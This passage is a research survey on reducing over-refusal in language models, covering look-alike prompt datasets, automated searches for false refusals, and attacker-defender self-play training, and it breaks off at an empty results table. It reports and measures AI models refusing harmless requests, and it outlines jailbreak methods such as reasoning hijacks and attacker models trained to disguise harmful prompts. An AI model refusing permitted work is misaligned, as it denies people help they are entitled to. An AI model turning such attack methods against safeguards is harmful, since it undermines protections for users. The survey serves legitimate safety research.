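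| Model and harmless data | Koala | JailbreakBench, harmless half | GSM8K | OR-Bench-Hard | ASR, SorryBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 5.0% | 10% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| with Alpaca | 57.2% | 96% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| with trigger-matched prompts | 21.1% | 56% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.3% | 6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 90.7% |
| with Alpaca | 43.3% | 90% | 30.4% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
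| with trigger-matched prompts | 15.0% | 75% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 4.9% |

The Alpaca results are suspiciously bad. It is hard to see why a model just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions would refuse 96% of school maths problems. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on ordinary instructions was enough to keep refusals of plainly worded prompts low. The table therefore probably overstates the advantage of trigger-matched prompts. Counting refusals by key phrases may also distort the figures.

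A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing versions of the researchers' own data. GPT-4o rewrote the matched prompts to remove one or several of the original details. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% with the original matched prompts to 54.6% with one detail removed and 60.3% with several removed, while SorryBench ASR fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Closer matches thus kept the model more helpful but somewhat less safe.

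Trigger-matched prompts also reduced refusals of harmless prompts in reinforcement learning. Llama 3 refused 18% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts when trained with them, compared with 67% when trained with Alpaca. However, its attack success rate on SorryBench was higher, at 25.3% compared with 8.2%.

### Separating the two kinds of prompt before safety training

Harmless prompts that look like attacks can also prepare a model for safety training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) teach the model to distinguish these prompts from harmful ones before teaching it to refuse.

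Like Chen and colleagues, they trace over-refusal to overlapping gradients. They write *K*(*x*′, *x*) for how strongly a training step on prompt *x* changes the model's output on prompt *x*′, and found that *K* between harmful prompts and look-alikes stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. They also proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that

‖*K*(*x*′, *x*)‖ ≤ *c* *h*′ᵀ*Qh* + Δ

Here *h* and *h*′ are the model's activations for the two prompts at a chosen middle layer, *Q* is a weighting matrix, *c* is a constant and Δ is a small error. The bound holds when the later layers are frozen. It implies that moving the two sets of activations apart lowers the upper limit on *K*. For example, if *Q* is the identity matrix and the activations are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their product is 0.8. If training moves the second to (0, 1), the product falls to 0. A lower limit does not guarantee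 a lower *K*, so the researchers also measured *K* on 25 prompts of each kind and found that it dropped substantially.

Their method, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), has two stages:

1. Train on 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts with a contrastive loss, which pulls activations of the same kind together and pushes different kinds apart. It pushes hardest on the pairs that the model confuses most.
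2. Fine-tune as usual on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals.

To isolate the effect of the contrastive stage, the comparison method uses the same XSTest prompts directly in the second stage. The table gives compliance on three other sets of harmless prompts and omits XSTest because both methods use it for training.

| Model and training | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
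|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| with look-alikes mixed in | 69% | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| with DCR | 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| with look-alikes mixed in | 53% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| with DCR | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| with look-alikes mixed in | 59% | 87% | 85% | 91% |
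| with DCR | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

DCR did better on every harmless set with almost no loss of safety, but it reduced ability somewhat. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model rated the DCR model's answers better than the standard model's only 46% of the time.

The comparison favours DCR because its contrastive stage balances harmful prompts and look-alikes in every batch. The baseline that mixes look-alikes into ordinary fine-tuning has four harmful prompts for every look-alike, and look-alikes make up barely 1% of its data. Some of DCR's advantage may therefore come from this balance, and a one-to-one mix in ordinary fine-tuning would have been a stronger baseline. The safety tests also used fixed lists of harmful prompts and no adaptive attacker.

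### Teaching reasoning models to recover from needless doubt

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives over-refusal more opportunity to develop. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on harmless prompts that the model refused. When the reasoning began helpfully, early steps averaged above 4.5 out of 5, but scores declined, often to below 2, after the model raised an unnecessary safety concern. Harmful answers developed in a similar way from reasoning that began safely. Zhu and colleagues blame training data in which every chain of thought is flawless, so the model never practises recovering from a mistake.

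The training data contains deliberate mistakes followed by corrections. For a harmless prompt, a teacher model takes a helpful chain of thought and inserts a step that misreads the request as dangerous, then a step that recognises the false alarm. The original reasoning then continues to a helpful answer. For a harmful prompt, the first inserted step starts to justify helping, and the second leads back to a refusal. The dataset has 800 harmful examples and 200 harmless ones.

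The table compares the result on the 7B model with results from two other safety-trained versions, STAR-1 (which used 1,000 examples) and RealSafe-R1 (which used 15,000). In the hijacking attack, the attacker supplies the start of a chain of thought that already leans towards a harmful answer.

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | ASR, reasoning hijack | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak |
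|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 74.7% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| STAR-1 | 17.3% | 54.7% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 4.8% | 14.7% | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| AdvChain | 9.0% | 9.3% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

AdvChain kept over-refusal close to the original level, and accuracy on maths and coding tests barely changed. But the experiment does not show how much the corrections contributed, because AdvChain also had 200 harmless prompts, whereas STAR-1 has only harmful ones. Training a third model on those 200 prompts with ordinary helpful reasoning would have separated the two effects.

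### How many harmless prompts, and which ones

The refusal rule suggests why the ratio of attacks to look-alikes matters. Suppose a defender recognises a prompt's style but not its intent. In a one-to-one mix, a prompt in that style has a 0.5 probability of being harmful, so the style alone gives no reason to refuse if a false refusal and a harmful answer are equally bad. With four attacks per look-alike, the probability is 0.8, and refusing on style is better unless a false refusal is more than four times as bad as a harmful answer.

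There is little direct evidence on the best ratio of harmless to harmful prompts. Gupta and colleagues tried only one to one. Zhu and colleagues varied the ratio but kept the total at 1,000 examples, so every added harmless prompt replaced a harmful one. As the harmless share grew, over-refusal fell and the attack success rate (ASR) rose. *DataRx* (2026) varied the amount of safety data mixed into fine-tuning on school maths problems, and found that safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts. With one dataset, adding more safety data sometimes raised ASR, possibly because the model overfitted to a narrow set of risks.

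A training mix can also contain many harmless prompts but few that look like attacks. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) mixes harmful and harmless prompts equally for reinforcement learning, but takes only a tenth of the harmless ones from OR-Bench and the rest from general instructions, so OR-Bench's look-alikes make up about one prompt in twenty.

A smaller share of harmless prompts may be enough if they closely resemble the prompts the model should refuse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. Training on refusals alone raised the model's refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%, even though the training prompts were all political. The researchers then rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones on the same topic and added about 5,000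 of these to some 32,000 harmful prompts. On held-out pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, false refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. They tested one topic and mostly one model.

López-Ávila and colleagues also found that replacing another model's answers to general harmless prompts with Qwen's own cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, with a modest rise in harmful answers. This agrees with the finding in *Fail-Closed Alignment* that ready-made answers hurt both compliance and safety.

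The wording of the harmless prompts also matters. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse harmless prompts that state a protective purpose, such as asking for security measures to prevent an attack, but refuse about 18–20% of ambiguous prompts that share keywords with a harmful request. Training mostly on prompts that state a protective purpose would therefore give the defender little practice on the ambiguous prompts it wrongly refuses.

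### The refusals that remain

Even the best mixed model in Gupta and colleagues' experiment refused 30% of WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style harmless prompts. The 3B model refused more than the 8B model, and the researchers suggest that distinguishing style from intent requires model capacity. But size doesn't fully explain the refusals, because in *WildTeaming at Scale*, Llama 2 7B refused only 1.6% of the same kind of prompt and the 13B version refused 2.4%. Those models trained on 50,000 such prompts, while Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200. The Llama 2 models also started from base models with no safety training, whereas Gupta and colleagues' 8B model started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused 22.4%. The amount of data and the starting point probably matter more than size in this size range.

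Current models still refuse harmless prompts that look like attacks. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replaced the harmful terms in prompts with harmless ones, translated the results into as many as 60 languages, and wrapped some in jailbreak templates. Eight open models refused between 5% and 56% of the wrapped harmless prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B answered fewer than 0.1% of the wrapped harmful prompts but refused 31.1% of the harmless ones. The 8B and 70B versions of Apertus, a Swiss model, refused similar shares of the harmless prompts (5.3% and 6.0%).

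Neuwinger and colleagues also trained on matched pairs, with mixed results. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B cut its average ASR on the HarmBench prompts from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised refusals of their harmless counterparts from 2.7% to 28.4%. A second stage, preference training, taught the model to favour the better of its own sampled answers. It brought refusals down to 19.8% and ASR to 2.9%. After the second stage, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 5.3%, close to the original 4.5%, but its accuracy on school maths had fallen from 84.0% to 68.5%.

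Some of the refusals may be reasonable. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who spoke the languages to check the labels, the experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened prompt still seemed harmful. The benchmark therefore probably overstates over-refusal. Look-alike training data can contain the same errors, and a defender that learns to answer mislabelled prompts will become easier to attack, so label errors may account for part of the increase in ASR from mixing.

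## Generating look-alike prompts and searching for false refusals

Training on look-alike prompts takes hundreds or thousands of them, and people write them slowly, so developers automate the work in two ways. They use a language model to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that keep the alarming wording, or they search for harmless prompts that a particular model refuses.

The Self-RedTeam work includes a request for a program that deletes government files and a harmless look-alike, a request for a program that reads public government files. The second request changes only the part that made the first harmful. An automatic method has to make this kind of change without a person choosing the words, then check that the new request is harmless and that models actually refuse it.

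### Rewriting harmful seeds

Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench in four steps:

1. They asked Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, for harmful prompts, twenty at a time, until they had 2,000 in each of ten categories such as violence, privacy and deception.
2. The same model rewrote each seed as five new prompts. Its instructions included five sample rewrites and ruled out overtly harmful words, words such as "legal" that would give the answer away, and fictional settings. Without these rules it tended to turn car theft into car theft in a film.
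3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each explained and then gave a verdict on every new prompt, and the majority decided.
4. Prompts that the judges flagged got a second chance. Mistral 7B, which refuses little, answered them, and the prompt went into the dataset if the judges considered the answer safe.

Asking for five rewrites at once produces prompts that vary in how closely they resemble the original. From the seed about deleting government files, the model might write one request for a program that reads public files, another for a program that archives old files, and a third for a program that clears files off a government server. The last request is harmless if the user runs the server, but the judges have only the text of the prompt.

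Cui and colleagues checked the judges on 100 prompts. The three models agreed with the reference label 93% of the time, compared with 94% for a human expert and between 71% and 78% for three hired workers. The judges accepted 96% of the safe prompts but also 16% of the toxic ones. If one candidate in ten is toxic, which the researchers consider an overestimate, the judges would accept 864 safe prompts and 16 toxic ones from 1,000 candidates, so 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic.

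That estimate is uncertain. The percentages imply that only about 25 of the 100 prompts were toxic, so the 16% comes from just four mistakes. If a quarter of all candidates were toxic, as in this sample, about 5% of the prompts left after filtering would be toxic. The reference label was also a majority vote that included the expert and the model judges, which makes both look more accurate. The choice of judges affects the results too. Cui and colleagues left out Claude 3 Opus because it labeled many prompts toxic that the other judges accepted, and it agreed with Llama 3 70B only 56% of the time.

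Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, replaced the single rewrite with a loop in which one model criticises another's drafts:

1. A large Llama model extracts the people, places, objects and concepts from harmful prompts in eight existing datasets. These lists serve as raw material and keep the new prompts varied.
2. A generator model writes a harmless prompt that looks unsafe.
3. A discriminator model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe and gives reasons. The generator uses those reasons to make its next draft look worse while staying harmless.
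4. Four other models, from 1 billion to over 100 billion parameters, answer the prompt. It survives only if at least one of them refuses.
5. An orchestrator model decides whether the prompt is a valid case of over-refusal. If not, the loop runs again.

The resulting dataset has about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts in 44 categories. Eight models refused an average of about 40% of the test prompts, compared with 6% of a sample of OR-Bench and 12% of XSTest. Humans annotated only the test prompts. The training prompts rely on the models' judgments, and the discriminator is instructed to lean towards "safe" in ambiguous cases.

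### Searching for what one model refuses

A fixed set of prompts reveals fewer false refusals as models improve. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 34.7% of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts, and the early 2024 version refused 0.9%. Searching for prompts that the current model wrongly refuses produces new failures each time, which the next round of training needs to fix.

An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts from scratch, one token at a time, with an algorithm originally designed for jailbreaks. At each step the algorithm uses the model's gradients to choose a token that raises

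log π(*q* | context) + β log π(refusal | *q*)

where *q* is the prompt, π is the target model's probability, and "refusal" is a stock opening such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that." The first term keeps the prompt fluent and on topic, and the second makes a refusal likely. Using the method requires access to the model's weights.

No term in this formula rewards harmless prompts, and the most reliable way to provoke a refusal is to ask for something terrible. An and colleagues therefore limit β, the weight on the refusal score. Suppose that a question about killing mosquitoes has a fluency score of −20 and a refusal score of −4, while a question about killing a person scores −21 and −0.5. With β at 0.1, the totals are −20.4 and −21.05, and the search selects the question about mosquitoes. With β at 1, they are −24 and −21.5, and it selects the question about killing a person. The method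 also raises β gradually as the prompt grows, because a high value from the start produced harmful prompts.

Limiting β works only because models tend to refuse harmless prompts with less certainty than harmful ones. When a harmful and a harmless prompt from XSTest were paired at random, Llama 2's refusal likelihood was higher for the harmful one about 79% of the time. Refusal likelihood is therefore useful but not accurate enough to filter out every harmful prompt, so the researchers removed the rest by hand.

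The PHTest benchmark consists of 3,260 prompts kept from running the search on three small open models. Some of these prompts contain no sensitive word, unlike those in most older tests. The prompts also caused false refusals in models not used in the search. Claude 3 Opus refused 21% of the prompts labelled harmless, and Claude 2.1 refused 70%. PHTest also revealed side effects of jailbreak defences. Circuit breakers had raised refusals of ordinary user conversations only slightly, but they considerably increased false refusals on PHTest.

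#### Evolving prompts

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, start from an existing instruction and improve it over several rounds, using an explicit score for how strongly the target model refuses. The score of a prompt *x* is an average over *K* sampled responses:

*F*(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σ [log *r*(*y*ₖ) + λ *c*(*y*ₖ)]

Here *r*(*y*ₖ) is a small classifier's probability that response *y*ₖ is a refusal, *c*(*y*ₖ) is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, and λ balances the two. A high score means that the model refuses and does so confidently. Each round has four steps:

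1. GPT-4o rewrites the current prompt in several ways, by adding a suspicious context, sensitive words or extreme emotion, and justifies why each version is harmless.
2. GPT-4o, acting as judge, checks the versions against those justifications and discards any it considers unsafe.
3. The highest-scoring versions are paired, and GPT-4o combines each pair into new prompts, which face the same check.
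4. The best prompt of the round replaces the current one if it scores higher. If it scores lower, it replaces the current one with probability exp((*F*_new − *F*_old)/τ), where τ shrinks over time.

The last step stops the search from getting stuck. If λ is 1, a prompt with *r* = 0.9 and *c* = −0.1 scores about −0.2, and one with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.5 scores about −1.2. With τ at 1, the search would move from the first prompt to the second about 37% of the time, and it may find a better prompt from there.

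Wu and colleagues searched against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting from 800 instructions, and kept 582 prompts. They then measured how often nine models refused these and older sets:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | EvoRefuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (search target) | 13% | 5% | 8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5% | 14% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemma-7B | 11% | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
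| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 7% | 3% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 9% | 10% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 27% | 12% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 6% | 9% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 | 19% | 18% | 31% | 74% |

The eight models other than the target refused 31% of the EvoRefuse prompts on average, compared with 8% of the XSTest prompts. The effect of the search is therefore partly specific to Llama, but much of it carries over to other models. Claude 3.5 refused more than the target did. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

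#### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs until something breaks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, apply it to refusals. Their starting pool is a few hundred prompts that the target model already refuses wrongly, sorted into eight safety categories. The algorithm chooses where to search next by the score

*r*/*n* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

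where *r* is the total reward a category or prompt has earned, *n* is how often the search has visited it, and *t* is the number of visits overall. After 12 visits, a category with a reward of 6 from 10 visits scores 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30. One with a reward of 0.8 from 2 visits scores 0.4 + 1.58 = 1.98 and goes next, because the search knows less about it. The same rule picks the type of rewrite, such as inserting a sensitive word or changing the setting. A reasoning model also revises the instructions for each rewrite after seeing which versions worked.

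The reward comes from a judge that the researchers trained on human labels. It estimates the probability *p*_toxic that the prompt is harmful and the probability *p*_over that the model refused for safety reasons, and sets

reward = (*p*_over − *p*_toxic + 1)/2.

A harmless prompt that the model refuses might have *p*_over = 0.8 and *p*_toxic = 0.2, for a reward of 0.8. If the model answers it, *p*_over falls to about 0 and the reward falls to 0.4. A harmful prompt that the model rightly refuses might have *p*_over = 0.8 and *p*_toxic = 0.9, for a reward of 0.45, which is slightly more than the harmless prompt earns when answered. The reward alone therefore does little to keep the search from drifting towards harmful prompts. Separately, only prompts with *p*_toxic below 0.5 count as successes.

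On average, 6.98% of the generated prompts, or about 31 of the 450 per model, produced valid false refusals. That was more than double the rate of the other methods Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared. They collected 1,855 such prompts from their runs into a benchmark, and ten models refused an average of 63.56% of them. They also tried generating the prompts with reinforcement learning but found the results unsatisfactory. Self-play methods, which train the attacker and defender together on harmless seeds, depend on getting reinforcement learning to work for this task.

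### When the look-alike is harmful after all

Any of these methods can produce a prompt that deserves a refusal, and training the defender to answer it improves the over-refusal score. Estimates of how common such prompts are differ enormously, even for the same dataset:

- Two experts who labelled 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset flagged 2.9% of them. Cui and colleagues reviewed these and considered only about nine, or 0.7%, debatable.
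- Three language-technology practitioners working with Wu and colleagues rated 2% of OR-Bench unsafe and 5% debatable. They gave the EvoRefuse prompts the same ratings, and rated 6% of PHTest unsafe and 8% debatable.
- Twenty volunteers in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged about half of a sample from OR-Bench's hard subset to be harmful. They were close to evenly split on 32% of the prompts.

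The three groups probably answered different questions. Cui and colleagues count a prompt as harmless if a safe and useful answer exists, even if a bad actor could send the same words. The volunteers had to say whether the input was "toxic", which invites a guess about the sender's motive. Nearly all of them objected to a question about expressing controversial opinions online while avoiding detection, although a dissident has good reason to ask it. The volunteers' agreement with one another was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). The result therefore shows that OR-Bench's labels differ sharply from the judgement of ordinary readers, but not that half the hard subset is dangerous.

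Keeping only the prompts that models refuse makes label errors more common, whatever the labeling standard. Suppose that 18 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, in line with the estimate for OR-Bench. If models refuse 80% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, the refused prompts include about 14 harmful and 49 harmless ones, which raises the harmful share from 1.8% to 23%. Every method in this section selects for refusal at some point, so a label check made before that selection is weak evidence of the final dataset's accuracy.

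The judge is the main safeguard, and general-purpose models are weak judges of these cases. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.63 against the volunteers' majority view of which prompts were toxic, and the judge trained for ORFuzz had 0.86. The 0.86 is probably inflated because the researchers split the 2,500 labelled examples at random. Those examples came from about 500 prompts, each answered by five models, so most prompts in the test portion also appeared in training. In EvoRefuse, GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and justifications and then checked them as the safety judge, so it is likely to make the same mistake about a prompt in both roles.

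Under the refusal rule, such errors can train a defender to answer prompts it should refuse. Suppose the defender cannot tell 100 harmful prompts from 200 supposed look-alikes. If the labels are right, the probability of harm is one third, and a defender that treats a false refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad should answer. If half the look-alikes are really harmful, the probability is two thirds and it should refuse, but training on the wrong labels still rewards answering.

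### What to do with borderline prompts

An and colleagues label the doubtful cases separately. They call a prompt harmful if the user's intention can only be bad, harmless if it is innocent in most cases, and controversial if it falls between the two or if people disagree about the definition of harm. Of the 3,260 prompts in PHTest, 2,069 are harmless and 1,191 controversial. An and colleagues argue that refusing a harmless prompt is a bug, whereas refusing a controversial one may reflect a developer's preference. From Claude 2.1 to Claude 3 Sonnet, refusals fell from 70% to 34% on harmless prompts, but only from 87% to 62% on controversial ones. A developer could train on the harmless prompts alone and set a separate policy for the controversial ones.

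Zhang, Xu and colleagues keep the borderline prompts and change the target answer instead. Their annotators had to agree that a test prompt looked sensitive at a glance, was at least partly unsafe or sensitive, and was better met with a careful answer than a flat refusal. Each training answer points out that the request has more than one reading, answers the safe reading in full, warns about the unsafe one, and closes with a note of caution. For a request to clear files off a government server, the answer might explain how an administrator archives and deletes old records, and decline to help anyone without authorisation. A mislabelled prompt then does less damage, because the defender does not learn to comply with the harmful reading.

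López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of political prompts. The prompts in each pair concern the same event or institution and differ only in what they ask the model to do: one asks for a factual explanation, and the other asks the model to persuade. Adding a verification step to filter these pairs did not significantly reduce false refusals any further, perhaps because such closely matched pairs leave fewer ambiguous prompts to catch.

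### Effects of fine-tuning on the generated prompts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general instructions plus 1,300 FalseReject examples, and compared them with models trained on general instructions alone. The general instructions came from Tulu 3, which already includes safety data. The first three columns of the table show the share of responses that the researchers count as useful and safe, which means answering harmless prompts at least in part, and refusing harmful ones or answering only the safe part.

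| Model and training data | FalseReject test | OR-Bench-Hard | SorryBench (harmful) | ASR under GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 65.5% | 53.3% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| with FalseReject | 99.2% | 77.5% | 94.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, general | 57.4% | 44.6% | 94.7% | not tested |
| with FalseReject | 98.8% | 64.7% | 95.6% | not tested |

Llama improved by 41 points on the FalseReject test, whose prompts came from the same generator as the training data, but by only 20 on OR-Bench-Hard. Even the 20-point gain may overstate how well the training generalizes, because OR-Bench was one of the datasets used to build FalseReject. A near-perfect score on a method's own test mostly shows that the model has learned that method's style of prompt.

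The scoring also favours the training, because a model that gave the same hedged partial answer to every request, harmful or not, would score 100% on both kinds of prompt. It is therefore hard to tell how far the fine-tuned models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and how far they have learned a kind of answer that the scoring never penalises.

Jailbreak attack success rates (ASRs) were lower after FalseReject training in all eleven reported comparisons, which covered three models and four attacks. Most of the differences were within a few points, on 200 harmful prompts. Look-alike training did not make these models easier to jailbreak, but they had little resistance to begin with. Even after training, ASRs were between 75% and 90% under AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts.

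Wu and colleagues ran a more demanding test because they started with a model that safety training had made over-cautious. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TRIDENT-Core, a safety dataset, with and without look-alike prompts from different sources. The last row shows the result of preference training that favors helpful answers over refusals.

| Training data | JailbreakV attacks not refused | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, SGTest | Over-refusal, EvoRefuse test |
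|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47% | 11% | 14% | 65% |
| TRIDENT-Core only | 19% | 47% | 45% | 93% |
| with OR-Bench prompts | 30% | 10% | 14% | 45% |
| with PHTest prompts | 29% | 9% | 11% | 39% |
| with EvoRefuse prompts | 26% | 6% | 8% | 32% |
| with EvoRefuse, preference training | 34% | 2% | 1% | 30% |

Look-alikes from any source undid the over-refusal on XSTest and SGTest, a set of harmless prompts drawn from Singaporean culture, but they also weakened the protection against jailbreaks. The share of jailbreak prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 19% to 26–30% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 34% with preference training, still below the original 47%. An unrefused jailbreak does not always produce a harmful answer, so these figures probably overstate the ASR.

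The EvoRefuse prompts did best overall, but they led PHTest by three points on XSTest (about eight of 250 prompts) and by seven points on their own test. Having look-alike prompts therefore mattered much more than where they came from. GPT-4o wrote the answers to the EvoRefuse prompts, which probably limited the damage from mislabelled prompts, since a safety-trained model seldom writes dangerous instructions. A developer who collected answers from an unrestricted model would lose that protection.

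## Rewarding the attacker for provoking false refusals

The defender's false refusals change as it trains, so some researchers have the attacker look for new ones. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, and gets a reward when the defender refuses a harmless one.

Under this rule, a defender that refuses everything still defeats every harmful prompt but loses on every harmless one. The rule should also discourage partial collapse. Suppose the defender learns to refuse anything framed as role-play because many attacks use that framing. The attacker can then win by wrapping harmless requests in role-play, which lowers the share of role-play prompts that are harmful until the framing no longer justifies a refusal. The same happens to the next cue the defender relies on, until only the content of the request predicts whether it is harmful. A fixed set of harmless look-alikes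 can remove only the cues that were a problem when someone wrote it.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu and colleagues train Self-RedTeam on 26,000 plain seed requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. In half of the rounds, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the seed, making a harmful request stealthier or a harmless one more suspicious. In the other half, the defender receives the seed unchanged. The defender never sees the attacker's private reasoning. WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

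The defender gains *r*_harm for a harmless response and loses *r*_harm for a harmful one. It also gains *r*_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses *r*_refusal for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the total, which makes the game zero-sum. One further term rewards both roles for following the output format, and another rewards the attacker for keeping a harmful seed harmful and a harmless seed harmless.

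*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps this two-part reward but trains separate models. The table gives the defender's total reward for each outcome. For Self-RedTeam, it sets both reward sizes to 1 as an example. MAGIC uses 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that is not a refusal | 0 | +0.5 |
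| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | +0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | −0.5 |

On a harmless seed, the Self-RedTeam attacker raises its score from −2 to 0 by provoking a refusal. On a harmful seed, it can raise its score from −2 to +2 with a successful jailbreak, so in this example a false refusal gains it half as many points.

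The attacker's written instructions fit this reward poorly. For harmless seeds, they state that the attacker wins by tricking the defender into a harmful response and loses if the response is harmless. A refusal is harmless, so the instructions, read literally, count a false refusal as a loss. The reward still favours false refusals, but the instructions steer the attacker's early attempts away from them. MAGIC reuses the same instructions.

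### MAGIC: separate models that take turns

Using one model for both roles saves memory, but several researchers argue that it weakens the attacks. Wen and colleagues say that opposite goals produce conflicting updates to the same weights. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, calculate that a small training step of size η on the defender's objective *J*_D changes the attacker's objective *J*_A by about η⟨∇*J*_A, ∇*J*_D⟩. Training the defender therefore changes the attacker's skill whenever this inner product is nonzero, whether or not the change helps the attacker find weaknesses. They propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights for each role. Its attackers succeeded about 15% more often than Self-RedTeam's against the same untrained Qwen models.

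MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Because safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker on 8,800 harmful prompts disguised with 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 20,000 harmless prompts disguised by another model. The two models then take turns training, with the defender training for 15 steps while the attacker stays fixed, and then they swap. The seeds are 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. For the refusal reward, MAGIC uses the seed's label, whereas Self-RedTeam labels the rewritten prompt.

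### AdvGame: rewarding confusion instead of failure

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also train two separate models, but they reject the zero-sum reward. In their game, AdvGame, the defender is meant to answer harmless prompts and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker were rewarded whenever the defender failed, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither an answer nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues consider that too easy, and expect a defender trained against such an attacker to be less robust.

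They therefore swap the defender's goals instead of negating them:

| Seed | The defender wins by | The attacker wins by eliciting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflecting better | A more compliant answer |
| Harmless | Complying more fully | A stronger deflection |

Gibberish now earns the attacker nothing on either kind of seed. The swapped reward differs from a zero-sum one only when the defender's response is neither a clean answer nor a clean deflection.

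Their objection applies to Self-RedTeam's game only on harmful seeds. The judge would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, which on a harmful seed raises the attacker's score from −2 to 0 in the example above. On a harmless seed, gibberish counts as a good answer and gives the attacker its worst score. Paulus and colleagues describe no ablation of AdvGame with a zero-sum reward, so the harm from gibberish-seeking attacks is plausible but not directly tested.

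AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons, because language models judge which of two responses is better more reliably than they assign numbers. Each round works as follows:

1. The attacker rewrites a seed in two ways.
2. The defender answers each version twice.
3. The judge picks the better answer to each version, and the defender learns to favour it.
4. The judge compares the two versions by the better answer that each received, and the attacker learns to favour the more successful one. A version that changes the seed's meaning loses automatically to one that does not.

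Under step 4, a rewrite gets credit only if it fools the defender on the defender's better attempt. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the winning text relative to the losing one and penalises drift from the original model.

### Results

The table shows each game's effect on two models that all three teams trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ASR is measured on WildJailbreak's adversarially framed harmful prompts. The Self-RedTeam figures come from the paper's main results, so they differ slightly from those from the appendix runs that compare Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training.

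| Game and model | ASR | Compliance, WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style harmless prompts | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
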